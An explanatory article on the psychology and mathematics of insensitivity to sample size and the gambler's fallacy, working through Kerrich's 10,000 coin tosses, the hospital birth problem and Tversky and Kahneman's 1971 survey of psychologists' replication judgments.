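# Insensitivity to sample size and the belief that chance corrects itself

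## A coin tossed ten thousand times: how chance deviations are diluted

Insensitivity to sample size is the tendency to judge how likely a sample result is, or how much it shows, with too little regard for the sample's size. The gambler's fallacy is the tendency to think an independent chance outcome is less likely because it has come up recently or often, as when a roulette player bets on black after a run of red. In the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that both errors come from a single habit of judgment. Researchers still dispute parts of that proposal, but the mathematics showing that both are errors is settled and fairly simple. A record of coin tosses from the Second World War illustrates most of it.

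### Kerrich's tosses

John Kerrich (1903–1985), a mathematics lecturer at Witwatersrand University in South Africa, was visiting his wife's family in Copenhagen when Germany invaded Denmark in 1940. According to O'Reilly's *26 Answers to the chapter questions*, the occupiers held him in a camp in Jutland until 1945, and he took up experiments in probability as a pastime. He and another internee tossed a coin 10,000 times and recorded the results, which Kerrich published in a short book in 1946.

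The blog post *graphs of day 24* (2012) reproduces his running totals. Four of them appear below, each beside the typical gap for a fair coin after the same number of tosses.

| Tosses | Heads | Gap from half | Share of heads | Typical gap, in heads | Typical gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −1 | 40% | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 44 | −6 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 502 | +2 | 50.2% | 15.8 | 1.6 |
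| 10,000 | 5,067 | +67 | 50.67% | 50 | 0.5 |

Kerrich was one head short of half after ten tosses and 67 heads over half after ten thousand, yet the share of heads finished much closer to one half than it began. *Chapter 16 The Law of Averages*, a set of notes on the statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, gives the general rule that with more tosses "the chance error gets bigger in absolute terms" but smaller compared to the number of tosses.

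The rule describes the typical size of the gap, and a single record need not follow it at every step. Kerrich's coin was 18 heads over half after 700 tosses, 2 over after 1,000, 33 over after 5,000, 9 over after 6,000, and 67 over at the end. Other people's records vary too. Macmillan's *The idea of probability*, a textbook chapter, lists 2,048 heads in 4,040 tosses by the French naturalist Buffon, which is 28 over half, and 12,012 in 24,000 by the English statistician Karl Pearson, which is 12 over. Pearson made more than twice as many tosses as Kerrich, yet his raw count of heads ended closer to half. The typical gap for 24,000 tosses is 77 heads, so his result was well within it.

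Kerrich's deviation of 67 is not suspicious either. In 10,000 tosses, a fair coin ends at least that far from 5,000 heads, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time, and his result looks ordinary among the 100 simulated runs in *graphs of day 24*.

### Why the count drifts while the proportion settles

A sample is the set of cases someone has observed, and the population is the larger group or process they come from. Kerrich's sample was 10,000 tosses, and the population was the endless series of tosses his coin could have produced. Two outcomes are independent if one does not change the probability of the other.

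The typical gaps in the table follow from the independence of the tosses. If heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, a fair toss has an average score of 1/2. Each result is exactly 1/2 away from that average, so the variance of a toss (the average squared distance) is 1/4. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the number of heads in n tosses has a variance of n/4. Its square root, √n/2, is the typical distance between the number of heads and n/2. Dividing by n gives the typical distance between the proportion of heads and one half, which is 1/(2√n). With a hundred times as many tosses, the typical gap in the number of heads is ten times larger, while the gap in the proportion is ten times smaller.

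The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average or proportion and the true value. For an average it equals σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual cases (the square root of their variance). For a proportion with true value p it equals √(p(1−p)/n), which for a fair coin is the 1/(2√n) just found. Because of the square root of n, halving the standard error takes a sample four times as large.

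The law of large numbers is the theorem that the proportion of an outcome in a growing sample of independent trials converges to its true probability. It applies only to proportions, not to counts. UC Santa Cruz's lecture notes *Coin tosses* distinguish two readings of the remark that about half of many tosses will be heads. One is that the number of heads in n tosses will be close to n/2, and the other is that the percentage of heads will be close to 50. Only the second is right. An exactly even split becomes less likely as the number of tosses grows. A fair coin gives one in 25 per cent of ten-toss records, 8 per cent of hundred-toss records and 0.8 per cent of records of 10,000 tosses, the length of Kerrich's.

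As the number of draws grows, the observed percentage becomes more likely to be close to the true one. The UC Santa Cruz notes give the example of a box with three red tickets and seven blue ones, from which someone repeatedly draws a ticket and puts it back. After 10,000 draws, the chance that between 29.5 and 30.5 per cent of the tickets drawn were red is about 0.73. After a million draws, it is more than 0.99.

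### Ten heads in a row

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads ten times in a row. The next 100 tosses have an expected 50 heads, like any other 100 tosses, so the expected total is 60 heads in 110, or 54.5 per cent. With 10,000 further tosses instead, the expected total is 5,010 heads in 10,010, or 50.05 per cent. The percentage is then almost back to one half, but in both cases heads are still expected to lead tails by ten.

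In general, after k heads in a row and m further tosses, the expected share of heads is

1/2 + k / (2(k + m)).

As more outcomes arrive, an early deviation shrinks as a share of the total, even if no opposite deviation cancels it. The early run stays in the numerator while the denominator grows. This is called dilution. Tversky and Kahneman used the same word in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 survey of errors of judgment in *Science*, where they wrote that deviations in a chance process "are merely diluted".

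Early leads do often disappear. The lead of ten is only an expected value, and after m further tosses the actual lead typically differs from it by about √m. After 10,000 further tosses that difference is about 100, far more than the original ten. The chance that heads no longer lead is then about 46 per cent, and so is the chance that their lead has at least doubled, to 20 or more. An early lead vanishes because the tally moves at random, and the lead is as likely to grow as to shrink with each toss. If the tossing never stopped, heads and tails would be certain to draw level at some point, and heads would be equally certain to lead at some point by a hundred or a thousand. The levelling is not due by any particular toss, since the average wait for it is infinite.

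Kerrich's totals allow a rough check of whether chance corrects itself. Heads were ahead at the end of every block of a thousand tosses. If chance did correct itself, the block after each of these leads should have tended to hold fewer than 500 heads. The nine blocks after the first held 511, 497, 519, 504, 476, 507, 518, 504 and 529, so seven of them added to the lead. Nine blocks are too few to prove much, since a fair coin would put seven or more of them above 500 about 9 per cent of the time, but they show no sign of compensation. Someone who looked only at the sixth block, which held 476 heads after the first five thousand tosses had produced 33 more than expected, could easily have believed there was some.

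### A child with an IQ of 150

The same arithmetic applies to a question Tversky and Kahneman asked people in 1971. The mean IQ of the eighth graders in a city is known to be 100. A researcher selects a random sample of 50 of them, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. What mean IQ should the researcher expect for the whole sample?

The other 49 children are a random draw from a population with a mean of 100, so 100 is the best forecast for each of them. The expected total is 150 + 49 × 100 = 5,050, and the expected mean is 101. An answer of 100 implies that the remaining children will average just under 99, as if the first score had lowered theirs. Rabin (2000), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, reports that Tversky and Kahneman found a "surprisingly large" number of people who gave that answer. When Abraham and Schulz repeated the question in 1984, 13 of 22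 people (59 per cent) said 100 and 3 said 101. The standard error on that percentage is about ten percentage points, so the result shows that the mistake is common but gives only a rough estimate of how common. People may choose 100 partly because the question states that figure and the correct answer is so close to it.

Some random processes do correct themselves. A pack of cards holds 26 red cards and 26 black. If a dealer turns up ten reds in a row and sets them aside, 16 reds and 26 blacks remain, and the chance that the next card is red has fallen to 16 in 42, or 38 per cent. By the time the whole pack has been dealt, the early surplus of red has disappeared, because the pack started with equal numbers of each colour. If the dealer instead returns each card and shuffles, the draws are independent and the chance of red is 50 per cent every time. Believing that reds are running out is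 therefore sound reasoning when the cards are set aside, but it is the gambler's fallacy when they are returned. Coins, dice and roulette wheels work like the reshuffled pack, because one result does not change the chances of the next.

### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman attributed both errors to a shortcut they named representativeness, in which people judge how probable a result is by how much it resembles the population or process behind it. Under their 1972 definition, which Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022) quote in full in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?*, a representative result shares the essential properties of its population and shows the salient features of the process that generated it. For coin tosses, the first means roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, and the second means that the sequence looks irregular.

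In their best-known illustration, Tversky and Kahneman say people think six coin tosses are more likely to produce the sequence HTHTTH than HHHTTT, which does not look random, or HHHHTH, which does not look fair. Each exact sequence of six tosses has the same probability, 1 in 64.

The intuition is partly justified. Twenty of the 64 sequences contain three heads and only six contain five, so a person who answers a question about the number of heads, instead of the exact order, is right to favour three. This does not justify ranking HHHTTT below HTHTTH, because both have three heads. Counting the switches between heads and tails does not justify it either. HTHTTH, the sequence that looks most random, switches four times in five opportunities, and HHHTTT switches once. The average is two and a half, so HTHTTH alternates too much to be typical and is as far from the average as HHHTTT. Ten of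 the 64 sequences have four switches and ten have one.

Judging samples by resemblance easily leads people to ignore sample size. A sample with 60 per cent heads resembles a fair coin equally well whether it consists of ten tosses or a thousand, because the resemblance depends on the percentage. But a fair coin gives 60 per cent heads or more in 38 per cent of ten-toss samples, in 3 per cent of hundred-toss samples and in fewer than one in a billion samples of a thousand. Someone who judges by resemblance alone has no reason to think these probabilities differ. In a famous question about boys born in a large and a small hospital, most of Tversky and Kahneman's students saw no difference between the two.

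The gambler's fallacy follows if people expect a random sequence to resemble the process that produced it in every short stretch as well as in the whole. After a run of red, another red would make the stretch less like the output of a fair wheel and a black would make it more so, which is why black seems due. Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "belief in the law of small numbers", a joke about the law of large numbers, to the underlying expectation that small samples resemble their population as closely as large ones do. They found the belief even in experienced research psychologists, who were overconfident that results from small samples would replicate.

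Rabin, an economist then at Berkeley, built a model of this idea around the pack of cards. The person in the model watches independent outcomes but reasons as though they were drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls. For a fair coin, half the balls are heads. After one head, the person therefore puts the chance of another at (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1), which is one third if N is 4, four ninths if N is 10, and practically one half if N is very large. A smaller N means a stronger belief in the law of small numbers, and so a stronger expectation of a tail after a head, which is the gambler's fallacy.

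The model also predicts a mistake that looks like the opposite, which is reading too much into a short record. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three times in four, and it lands heads twice, the probability that it is biased is 69 per cent. A person who reasons as if drawing from an urn of four balls thinks a fair coin produces two heads only one time in six, instead of one in four, and so puts the probability at 75 per cent. Rabin's own example is an investor who believes that an average financial analyst succeeds in one year out of two. The investor takes two good years in a row as a sign of unusual talent, because they think an average analyst should not have them. People expect a reversal when they think they already know the odds, and infer a special cause when they don't.

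To make his model handle long sequences, Rabin assumed that someone refills the urn after every two draws, which he called highly artificial. He also pointed out that the formal results would hold even if people understood independent processes perfectly well and merely underestimated how common they are. On that reading, people make a factual mistake about which games are like cards and which are like coins.

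### The evidence for the shortcut

When people invent coin tosses, they produce the kind of sequences that the representativeness account predicts. Chance's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy* reports the common observation that people asked to make up 100 tosses avoid runs of five or more, although about 97 per cent of genuine hundred-toss records contain at least one. Kerrich's first hundred tosses contain a run of five heads and a run of five tails.

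In experiments by Rapoport and Budescu, which Rabin summarises, participants imagined 150 tosses of an unbiased coin, or 150 draws with replacement from a pack with equal numbers of red and black cards. They switched outcomes about 58 per cent of the time, where chance gives 50. Only 15 per cent of their triplets were all alike, against an expected 25, and only 4 per cent of their groups of four, against 12.5. They became less willing to extend a run as it grew, repeating an outcome 46 per cent of the time after it had appeared once, 38 per cent after twice and 30 per cent after three times or more. About 70 per cent of the participants showed this pattern, and some 15 per cent showed the reverse. Such data are difficult to read as beliefs about chance, because a request for a random-looking sequence may encourage people to avoid anything that looks orderly. Rabin also called the interpretation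 of many of these tasks problematic, because the instructions often did not spell out that the outcomes should be independent.

Questions that ask people to compare two sequences are weaker evidence than they seemed. In a 1972 problem, Kahneman and Tversky told participants that 72 of a city's families with six children had the birth order GBGBBG and asked how many had BGBBBB. The orders are equally likely, yet 75 of 92 people gave a number below 72. Leong and colleagues noticed that nobody had tried the question the other way round, so they ran an experiment with 388 students. Half got the original question and answered much as before, with 72 per cent judging the lopsided order, BGBBBB, rarer. The other half read that 72 families had the lopsided order and estimated how many had the balanced one, GBGBBG. Only 17 per cent of them judged the lopsided order rarer, and 57 per cent judged it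 more common. The reversal also appeared with sequences of four coin tosses.

Leong and colleagues explain this by the conventions of conversation. When people compare two things, they tend to use the more typical or prominent one as the reference point, and listeners assume they have done so. The birth-order problem states the number for one order, which makes that order the reference point, so participants take the other to be rarer. Participants made the same inference about red and blue marbles, where neither colour resembles the population more than the other. In a further experiment, 92 per cent of participants who learned that GBGBBG was the common order chose to mention it first, and 86 per cent of those who learned that BGBBBB was the common order chose to mention that one first.

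This seriously weakens the birth-order problem as evidence of faulty intuition. Representativeness may still play some part, because participants who saw the lopsided order first were somewhat less willing to call it common than the marble results would predict. The objection also doesn't apply to the sequences people invent themselves, where there is no comparison to interpret, or to the IQ question.

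### Whether a coin's past affects its next toss

All the calculations so far assume independence, but whether a physical coin meets that assumption is an empirical question. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) tested this on a very large scale in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had used a physical model in 2007 to predict a small departure from fairness. A coin flipped by hand wobbles slightly, so it spends a little more of its flight with its initial side facing up. In their model, the chance of landing on that side is about 51 per cent.

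Kerrich's record could not have settled the question, because he had not noted which side faced up before each toss. Even if he had, an effect of one percentage point would be hard to tell from luck, since the standard error of a proportion in 10,000 tosses is half a point. Bartoš and colleagues collected 350,757 flips, for which the standard error is less than a tenth of a point. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin in sequences of about 100, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves. They chose the starting side of each sequence at random, then started each later flip from the side on which the coin had just landed.

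The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. If the results were independent of the starting side, this count would typically differ from half the flips by about 296, but it differed by 2,700. Heads came up in 50.01 per cent of the flips, so the coins showed no bias towards either face. The same-side rate ranged from 49 to 60 per cent between participants and fell with practice. Without the four participants above 53 per cent, it was still 50.6 per cent. The participants knew the hypothesis while they were flipping. Bartoš and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone steered the results, but they could not rule it out.

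So successive flips in this procedure were not quite independent, because the side facing up at launch affects the result. A coin that has landed heads and starts the next flip heads up is slightly more likely to land heads again, which is the opposite of what the gambler's fallacy predicts. Ten heads in a row do not raise that chance further, because only the starting side matters. In the example of the ten heads, a same-side chance of 50.8 per cent makes the expected lead of heads about 10.02 instead of 10 after any number of further flips. This difference disappears if the tosser picks the starting side at random each time.

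A long run of heads can be a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, and so also a reason to expect another head. A post on the American Mathematical Society's blogs quotes a writer who would expect another head after seeing twenty. Suppose that one coin in a thousand has two heads. After ten heads in a row, the odds that the coin has two heads are about even, and the chance of an eleventh head is about 75 per cent.

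Someone who can see the coin before the toss can profit slightly from the same-side tendency. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a player who bets a dollar on the starting side in each of a thousand tosses would gain 19 dollars on average, and they recommend hiding the starting side when a toss decides anything important. The tendency doesn't help a gambler who knows only that the last few tosses were heads and bets on tails for that reason.

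## Two hospitals and the days with more than 60 per cent boys

The hospital question is the best-known test of whether people take sample size into account. Kahneman and Tversky first published it in 1972 and used it again in their later survey of errors of judgment. A town has two hospitals, a larger one with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Respondents must say which hospital recorded more such days.

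Of 95 undergraduates, 21 chose the larger hospital, 21 chose the smaller one, and 53 answered "about the same", which the question defined as within 5 per cent of each other. The correct answer is the smaller hospital.

Those totals seem to combine two wordings. Noll and Sharma (2014), in *Qualitative meta-analysis on the Hospital Task*, a review of studies that used the question, report that some students read "less than" where others read "more than". Fifty students answered the "more than" version, and 10 of them chose the smaller hospital, 12 the larger and 28 neither. By subtraction, 45 students answered the "less than" version, for which the larger hospital is correct, and 9 of them chose it. If so, 19 of the 95 students, or 20 per cent, were right. If they had all picked an answer at random, about a third would have been right.

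### Fifty-five days and twenty-five days

With 15 births, more than 60 per cent means at least ten boys. Of the 32,768 equally likely orders of boys and girls, 4,944 contain ten boys or more, so the chance is 15.1 per cent. With 45 births, more than 60 per cent means at least 28 boys, and the same calculation gives 6.8 per cent. Over 365 days, the smaller hospital would have on average about 55 days with more than 60 per cent boys, and the larger one about 25.

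The smaller hospital records more days with over 60 per cent boys, even though it needs a higher percentage for a day to count. Because births come in whole numbers, it needs at least ten boys in 15, or 67 per cent, while the larger hospital can qualify with 62 per cent. The difference in standard error outweighs this disadvantage. The daily percentage typically differs from 50 by about 13 points in the smaller hospital and by about 7.5 in the larger.

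### Average heights in samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 men

Tversky and Kahneman report that participants in a companion study thought an average height above six feet was equally likely in random samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 men.

Suppose men's heights average 5 feet 9 inches, with a standard deviation of three inches. About 16 per cent of individual men are taller than six feet. The average height of ten men exceeds six feet in about one in 1,300 samples. For 100 men, the average would have to be ten standard errors above its expected value, which in practice never happens.

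Representativeness would account for both results. People who judge by resemblance compare 60 per cent with 50 per cent, or six feet with the average man, and neither comparison involves the number of cases. The theory therefore predicts a specific wrong answer, "about the same", which most students gave. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the effect of sample size is "evidently not part of people's repertoire of intuitions".

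### One day or a whole year

Other evidence suggests that people do understand the effect of sample size. Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first version of the law of large numbers, wrote to Leibniz that "even the stupidest man" knows by instinct that more observations make a conjecture more certain. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder tested children with a box in which balls fall through a funnel into two equal slots. From the age of about 11 or 12, children understood that a large batch of balls would divide more evenly than a small one.

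Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) argued in *Intuitions About Sample Size* that the two groups of researchers had been asking different kinds of questions. Some questions are about how close one sample comes to the true value. If 25 men register for the draft at one post office and 100 at another, which office's average height is likely to be closer to the national average? Other questions are about how results vary over many samples. If the two offices register those numbers every day for a year, which will have more days when the average height is six feet or more?

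They argue that people share Bernoulli's intuition that a larger sample gives a better estimate, and they call this intuition the empirical law of large numbers to distinguish it from the theorem. The intuition is enough to answer a question about one sample, but it doesn't explicitly cover how the averages of many samples spread out, so people fail on questions about a whole year of daily samples.

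To test this, they collected results from eight articles in which 35 groups of participants had chosen between the larger sample, the smaller sample and no difference. In the six groups asked about single samples, between 56 and 87 per cent answered correctly, with a median of 76 per cent. In the 29 groups asked about many samples, between 7 and 59 per cent did, with a median of 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. A further 35 groups judged single samples in other ways, such as rating their confidence in an estimate. Only four of those groups largely neglected sample size.

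The hospital question can be asked about a whole year or a single day. In 1977 Evans and Dusoir gave each of 80 students one of four versions, all without the option "about the same". When asked which hospital had more days in a year with more than 60 per cent boys, 11 of 20 students chose the smaller one, about as many as would by guessing. When asked which hospital was more likely to have more than 60 per cent boys on one day, 17 of 20 did. The other two versions replaced "more than 60 per cent" with "all", and 14 of 20 students chose the smaller hospital for the year and 17 of 20 for the single day.

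The hospital that is more likely to have such a day is also expected to have more of them over a year, because the expected number is 365 times the chance on any given day. People who answer the first question correctly therefore have all the information they need for the second, but many evidently do not make the connection.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that when people have to imagine the spread of many averages, they imagine the spread of individual values instead. Sedlmeier asked 55 people to construct the distribution of average heights in samples of Israeli soldiers, and another 56 to do the same for the soldiers' individual heights. Each group did this for samples of 20 and of 200. All four typical distributions were practically identical. That is correct for individual heights, which vary as much in a large sample as in a small one, but wrong for averages, which vary less when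 the samples are larger. Well, Pollatsek and Boyce asked 21 people who had wrongly answered a question about many samples to recall the question. Eleven remembered it as being about a single sample, and only three remembered it correctly.

This gives a second explanation for the height result. Someone who pictures individual men will put the chance of exceeding six feet near 16 per cent for every sample size. This explanation also covers why the distributions people construct are too wide even for the smallest sample, which representativeness does not explain.

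### Objections to the distinction

The two post-office questions differ both in the number of days and in the averages they ask about. The one-day question asks which office's average is closer to the national figure, while the year-long question asks about averages far above it. People who believe only that bigger samples are better will get the first right, but may get the second wrong by choosing the larger office again. Well and colleagues, who devised the problem, considered whether the distinction between one sample and many explained their results and decided that it did not. They found that even with many samples, people paid comparatively good attention to sample size when asked about averages near the middle of the distribution.

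Noll and Sharma object that questions about many samples are simply harder to read, because they need phrases like "the number of days on which the average". Sedlmeier had tried to rule this out by showing participants on a screen how each day's sample produced a percentage and, for questions about many samples, how those percentages formed a distribution. Nobody reported difficulty understanding the task. The gap remained, with 39 per cent correct for many samples and 73 per cent for one, but each group had only 11 people.

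They also point out that the studies drew on different populations, and say that none was a randomised comparison of the versions. That last claim is overstated, since by their own account Evans and Dusoir assigned their four versions at random. Their experiment is the best evidence that asking about one day helps, because the two questions about more than 60 per cent boys differ in little else. With 20 students in each group, it gives only a rough idea of how much it helps.

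Some later results fit the distinction poorly. Reaburn asked 26 Australian students on a first-year statistics course which of two hospitals, with 50 and 10 births a day, was more likely to have at least 80 per cent girls on a particular day. Twelve of them (46 per cent) chose the smaller hospital, which is below the range that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had found for questions about one sample. Watson and Moritz asked 41 Australian schoolchildren whether a random sample with more than 80 per cent boys was more likely to contain 50 pupils or 20, and only eight chose the smaller sample. Sharma asked high-school students in Fiji whether 50 tosses of a coin or 10 were more likely to give at least 80 per cent heads. The chance is 5.5 per cent for 10 tosses and about one in 84,000 for 50, yet none of the 13 who answered chose 10. The groups were small and many of the participants were children,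 but asking about a single sample clearly does not guarantee that people will answer correctly.

### From 60 per cent to all boys

Another possibility is that 60 per cent is too close to half to seem remarkable. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested this by raising the cut-off. The table shows her results, as Noll and Sharma report them, alongside the expected number of days a year above the cut-off in hospitals with 15 and 45 births a day.

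| Share of boys | Days a year, smaller hospital | Days a year, larger hospital | Chose smaller | Chose "about the same" | Chose larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 55 | 25 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| More than 70% | 22 | 1.2 | 43% | 32% | 25% |
| More than 80% | 1.3 | 0.003 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| All | 0.01 | practically none | 54% | 27% | 19% |

Bar-Hillel's explanation keeps representativeness but adds a step. People first judge whether a result looks like the population. If it does, as 60 per cent seems to, they do not consider the sample. If it does not, they ask what sort of sample could have produced it, and then the smaller sample seems a better fit.

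The results are a problem for the simple version of the theory. Eighty per cent is just as far from 50 per cent in a small hospital as in a large one, so people who judged only by resemblance would answer "about the same" in every row. Students may also have sensed that the real difference between the hospitals grows as the cutoff rises. The smaller hospital has about twice as many days above 60 per cent as the larger one, but 18 times as many above 70 per cent and 480 times as many above 80 per cent. If so, their sense of it was crude, since the proportion of correct answers was no higher at 80 per cent than at 70. Even when all the babies were boys, almost half the students were wrong. With 136 students in all, the jump after the first row is probably real, but the differences between the other rows could be due to chance.

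The answer options also affect the results. Reagan found in 1989 that removing "about the same" raised the proportion of correct answers by more than 30 percentage points. Some of that increase must come from guessing, since people who would have chosen that option now have an even chance of being right. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also list the ratio between the two sample sizes as a factor, and some researchers have used ratios as large as 1,000 births to 5.

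Spelling out the numbers does not seem to help. In a 1997 study, Fischbein and Schnarch questioned 80 schoolchildren and 18 future mathematics teachers, none of whom had studied probability. They told them that more than 60 per cent meant more than 9 boys in the small hospital and more than 27 in the large one, but only one of the 98 chose the small hospital.

### The reasons students give

In Fischbein and Schnarch's study, older students were unexpectedly more likely than younger ones to think the hospitals would have equal numbers of such days. Ten per cent of fifth graders thought so, compared with 30 per cent in grade 7, 70 per cent in grade 9, 80 per cent in grade 11 and 89 per cent of the future teachers. Many of the younger children gave no answer, but the trend is just as strong among those who picked one of the options. Fischbein and Schnarch attribute it to both intellectual development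 and schooling. Noll and Sharma add that mathematics lessons in those years concentrate on proportions, so pupils may see a problem about equal ratios, since 9 out of 15 and 27 out of 45 are the same fraction.

If they are right, some people who say "about the same" are applying a rule from school rather than judging by resemblance. Students' explanations support this. One of Reaburn's students wrote that a percentage "is independent of the total number of births". Others argued that each baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl at either hospital. That is true, but it does not determine how much the daily percentage varies. The students who chose the larger hospital said that more births meant more girls, which confuses the number of girls with their share.

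Those who chose the smaller hospital often compared counts. To reach 80 per cent girls, a hospital with ten births needs only three more girls than half, while one with fifty needs fifteen more. The argument is good but leaves out that the number of girls also varies more in the larger hospital. The typical gap from half is 1.6 babies in ten births and 3.5 in fifty, so three extra girls are about twice the typical gap for ten births, and fifteen are more than four times the typical gap for fifty.

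A correct choice does not always come from correct reasoning. Watson gave 33 future high-school teachers the original problem to take home overnight, with "60% or more" in place of "more than 60%", and 18 chose the smaller hospital. One justified the choice by dividing both 27 and 9 by 30, which has no bearing on the problem. Four others tried a formal calculation but made mistakes and got a wrong answer.

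Training in statistics helps, but some trained people still make the error. Noll gave Watson and Moritz's question to 68 graduate teaching assistants at American universities, nearly all of whom had taken a graduate course in statistics. Fifty-five chose the smaller sample and 12 thought the two were equally likely to be the unusual one. Eleven of those 12 argued that both samples were random and came from schools with equal numbers of boys and girls, so there was no way to tell them apart. Two who reasoned this way in interviews were finishing master's degrees in statistics.

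### What people know about sample size

The claim that people have no intuition about sample size is too strong, and Kahneman and Tversky, who originated it, later qualified it. *On the study of statistical intuitions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) distinguishes errors of comprehension, where people do not accept the rule they have broken, from errors of application, where they accept the rule but fail to use it.

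A game of squash can go to 9 points or to 15. When many squash players were asked which length gives the better player a greater chance of winning, most said it made no difference. They were then told that the better player should prefer the longer game, because an unusual result is less likely in a large sample than in a small one. Almost all of them accepted this at once and admitted their mistake. If the better player wins 55 per cent of the rallies and every rally scores a point, the chance of winning is about 66 per cent in a game to 9 and 71 per cent in a game to 15. The players knew the principle but had not thought of a game of squash as a sample.

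Kahneman and Tversky show how a patient questioner could lead a student to the right answer about the hospitals. The student agrees that a day's births are a sample, then that large samples deserve more confidence, and finally that a day with more than 60 per cent boys is a serious departure from the truth. They warn that such hints may create the intuition that the questions are supposed to test. But they concede that it "may be misleading" to say people lack the correct intuition, because that suggests a more general failing than they found in their experiments.

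The evidence supports a narrower claim. Most people accept that larger samples are more trustworthy, but they often fail to see that smaller samples are more likely to give unusual results. They miss this most often when the question is about many samples, the result is only moderately unusual and "about the same" is among the answers. Representativeness is one plausible reason, but people may instead be applying a rule about ratios they learned at school, or may believe that nothing can be predicted about a random sample. The hospital question can't distinguish between these explanations.

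People may also judge samples by the wrong quantity. Experiments in Bar-Hillel's *The role of sample size in sample evaluation* (1979) found that people do judge larger samples to be more accurate, but they seemed to respond to the share of the population sampled rather than the number of cases. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think her data only partly support this. If this interpretation is right, people will trust some samples for a poor reason. A random sample of 50 people from a village of 100 covers half the population, while one of 1,000 from a country of 50 million covers one person in 50,000. If opinion is evenly divided, the standard error is about 5 percentage points in the village and 1.6 in the country.

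## Psychologists asked whether a result will replicate

Research psychologists choose sample sizes as part of their work, whereas the students and squash players may have had little reason to think about sampling before someone questioned them. A year before the hospital question appeared, Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971) on a questionnaire that 84 psychologists filled in at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. The paper also contains the question about the child with an IQ of 150, but its main subject is replication, running a study again to see whether the result recurs.

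The main question describes an experiment on 20 subjects with a significant result that confirms the respondent's theory. Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Here z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero, is 2.23. The respondent now has reason to test 10 more subjects, and must estimate the probability that the new group's results will be significant on their own by a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction and requires a z of at least 1.645.

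The median answer was 85 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman thought 48 per cent much more reasonable, but only 9 of the 84 psychologists gave an answer between 40 and 60 per cent.

### The power of ten more subjects

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. To calculate it, a researcher must assume an effect size, and the simplest choice is the one observed in the first experiment.

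With 20 subjects the standard error is σ/√20, so a z of 2.23 means that the average effect was 2.23 × σ/√20, or about half a standard deviation. With 10 subjects the standard error rises to σ/√10, so an effect of the same size gives an expected z of

2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58.

The expected z of 1.58 is slightly below the 1.645 needed for significance. The new group's actual z varies around 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1. To be significant, it must exceed 1.58 by about 0.07, which happens 47 per cent of the time.

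The figure of 48 per cent comes from treating the first result as an uncertain estimate. If all effect sizes seemed equally plausible beforehand, the uncertainty in the first result raises the variance of the new z from 1 to 1.5. The wider spread brings the probability slightly closer to one half. Someone who had reason to doubt the theory beforehand should give a lower figure.

An answer of 85 per cent would be about right for a new group of 29 subjects. Even a new group of 20, the same size as the original, would have only a 72 per cent chance of replicating the result.

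### A doctoral student with 40 animals

The psychologists also advised an imaginary doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and analysed a large number of variables. Most of the results were inconclusive, but one comparison gave t = 2.70, which was surprising and could be important for theory. (The statistic t is a version of z used when the researcher must estimate the standard deviation from the sample.) Of 75 respondents, 66 said that the student should replicate the study before publishing, and the median recommendation was to use 20 animals.

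The respondents had good reason to want a check on a result picked out from so many, but the check they proposed would often miss a real effect. An effect of the same size in 20 animals would give a t of about 1.9 and would be significant only a little over half the time.

Tversky and Kahneman then told the psychologists that the student had run 20 more animals and obtained t = 1.24, in the same direction but not significant. Nobody advised the student to pool the results and publish the conclusion as fact. Twenty-six recommended reporting a tentative finding, and 21 recommended running another group of animals. The most popular choice, with 30 votes, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups.

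The two results hardly differed. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the first group and 0.28 in the second, a gap of 0.15 with a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/20), or 0.27. Two groups of these sizes from the same population would differ by at least 0.15 about six times in ten. Those who looked for a cause in the animals, the season or the apparatus would most likely have been explaining noise.

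Tversky and Kahneman argued that the second result should have made the finding more credible, and it does, but only slightly. Pooling all 60 animals raises t from 2.70 to about 2.9, but this overstates the evidence because the student had picked the original comparison out of many. The result from the 20 new animals alone doesn't have that problem. If the effect is as large as it first appeared, that result is about 1.7 times as likely as it would be if there were no effect.

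### A failure that strengthens the finding

In another question, an investigator tested 15 subjects and reported a significant t of 2.46, a result that the respondent finds implausible. A second investigator repeated the procedure with 15 subjects and found an effect in the same direction that was not significant. The psychologists had to give the highest t in the second study that they would call a failure to replicate. Most counted a t of 1.70 as a failure.

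Pooling the two studies gives a t of about 3. If there were no effect, a t of at least 2.46 in either direction would occur about 3 per cent of the time with 15 subjects, and a t of at least 3 about 0.6 per cent of the time with 30. The second set of 15 subjects would therefore have strengthened the finding if the first investigator had tested them as part of the original study, but most respondents counted their data against it when another investigator tested them.

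Some respondents may have taken "failure to replicate" to mean only that the second result was not significant. A reviewer could use the phrase that way and still recognise that the second study had strengthened the evidence. But reviewers who count successes and failures would record one of each here and miss that both studies found an effect in the same direction.

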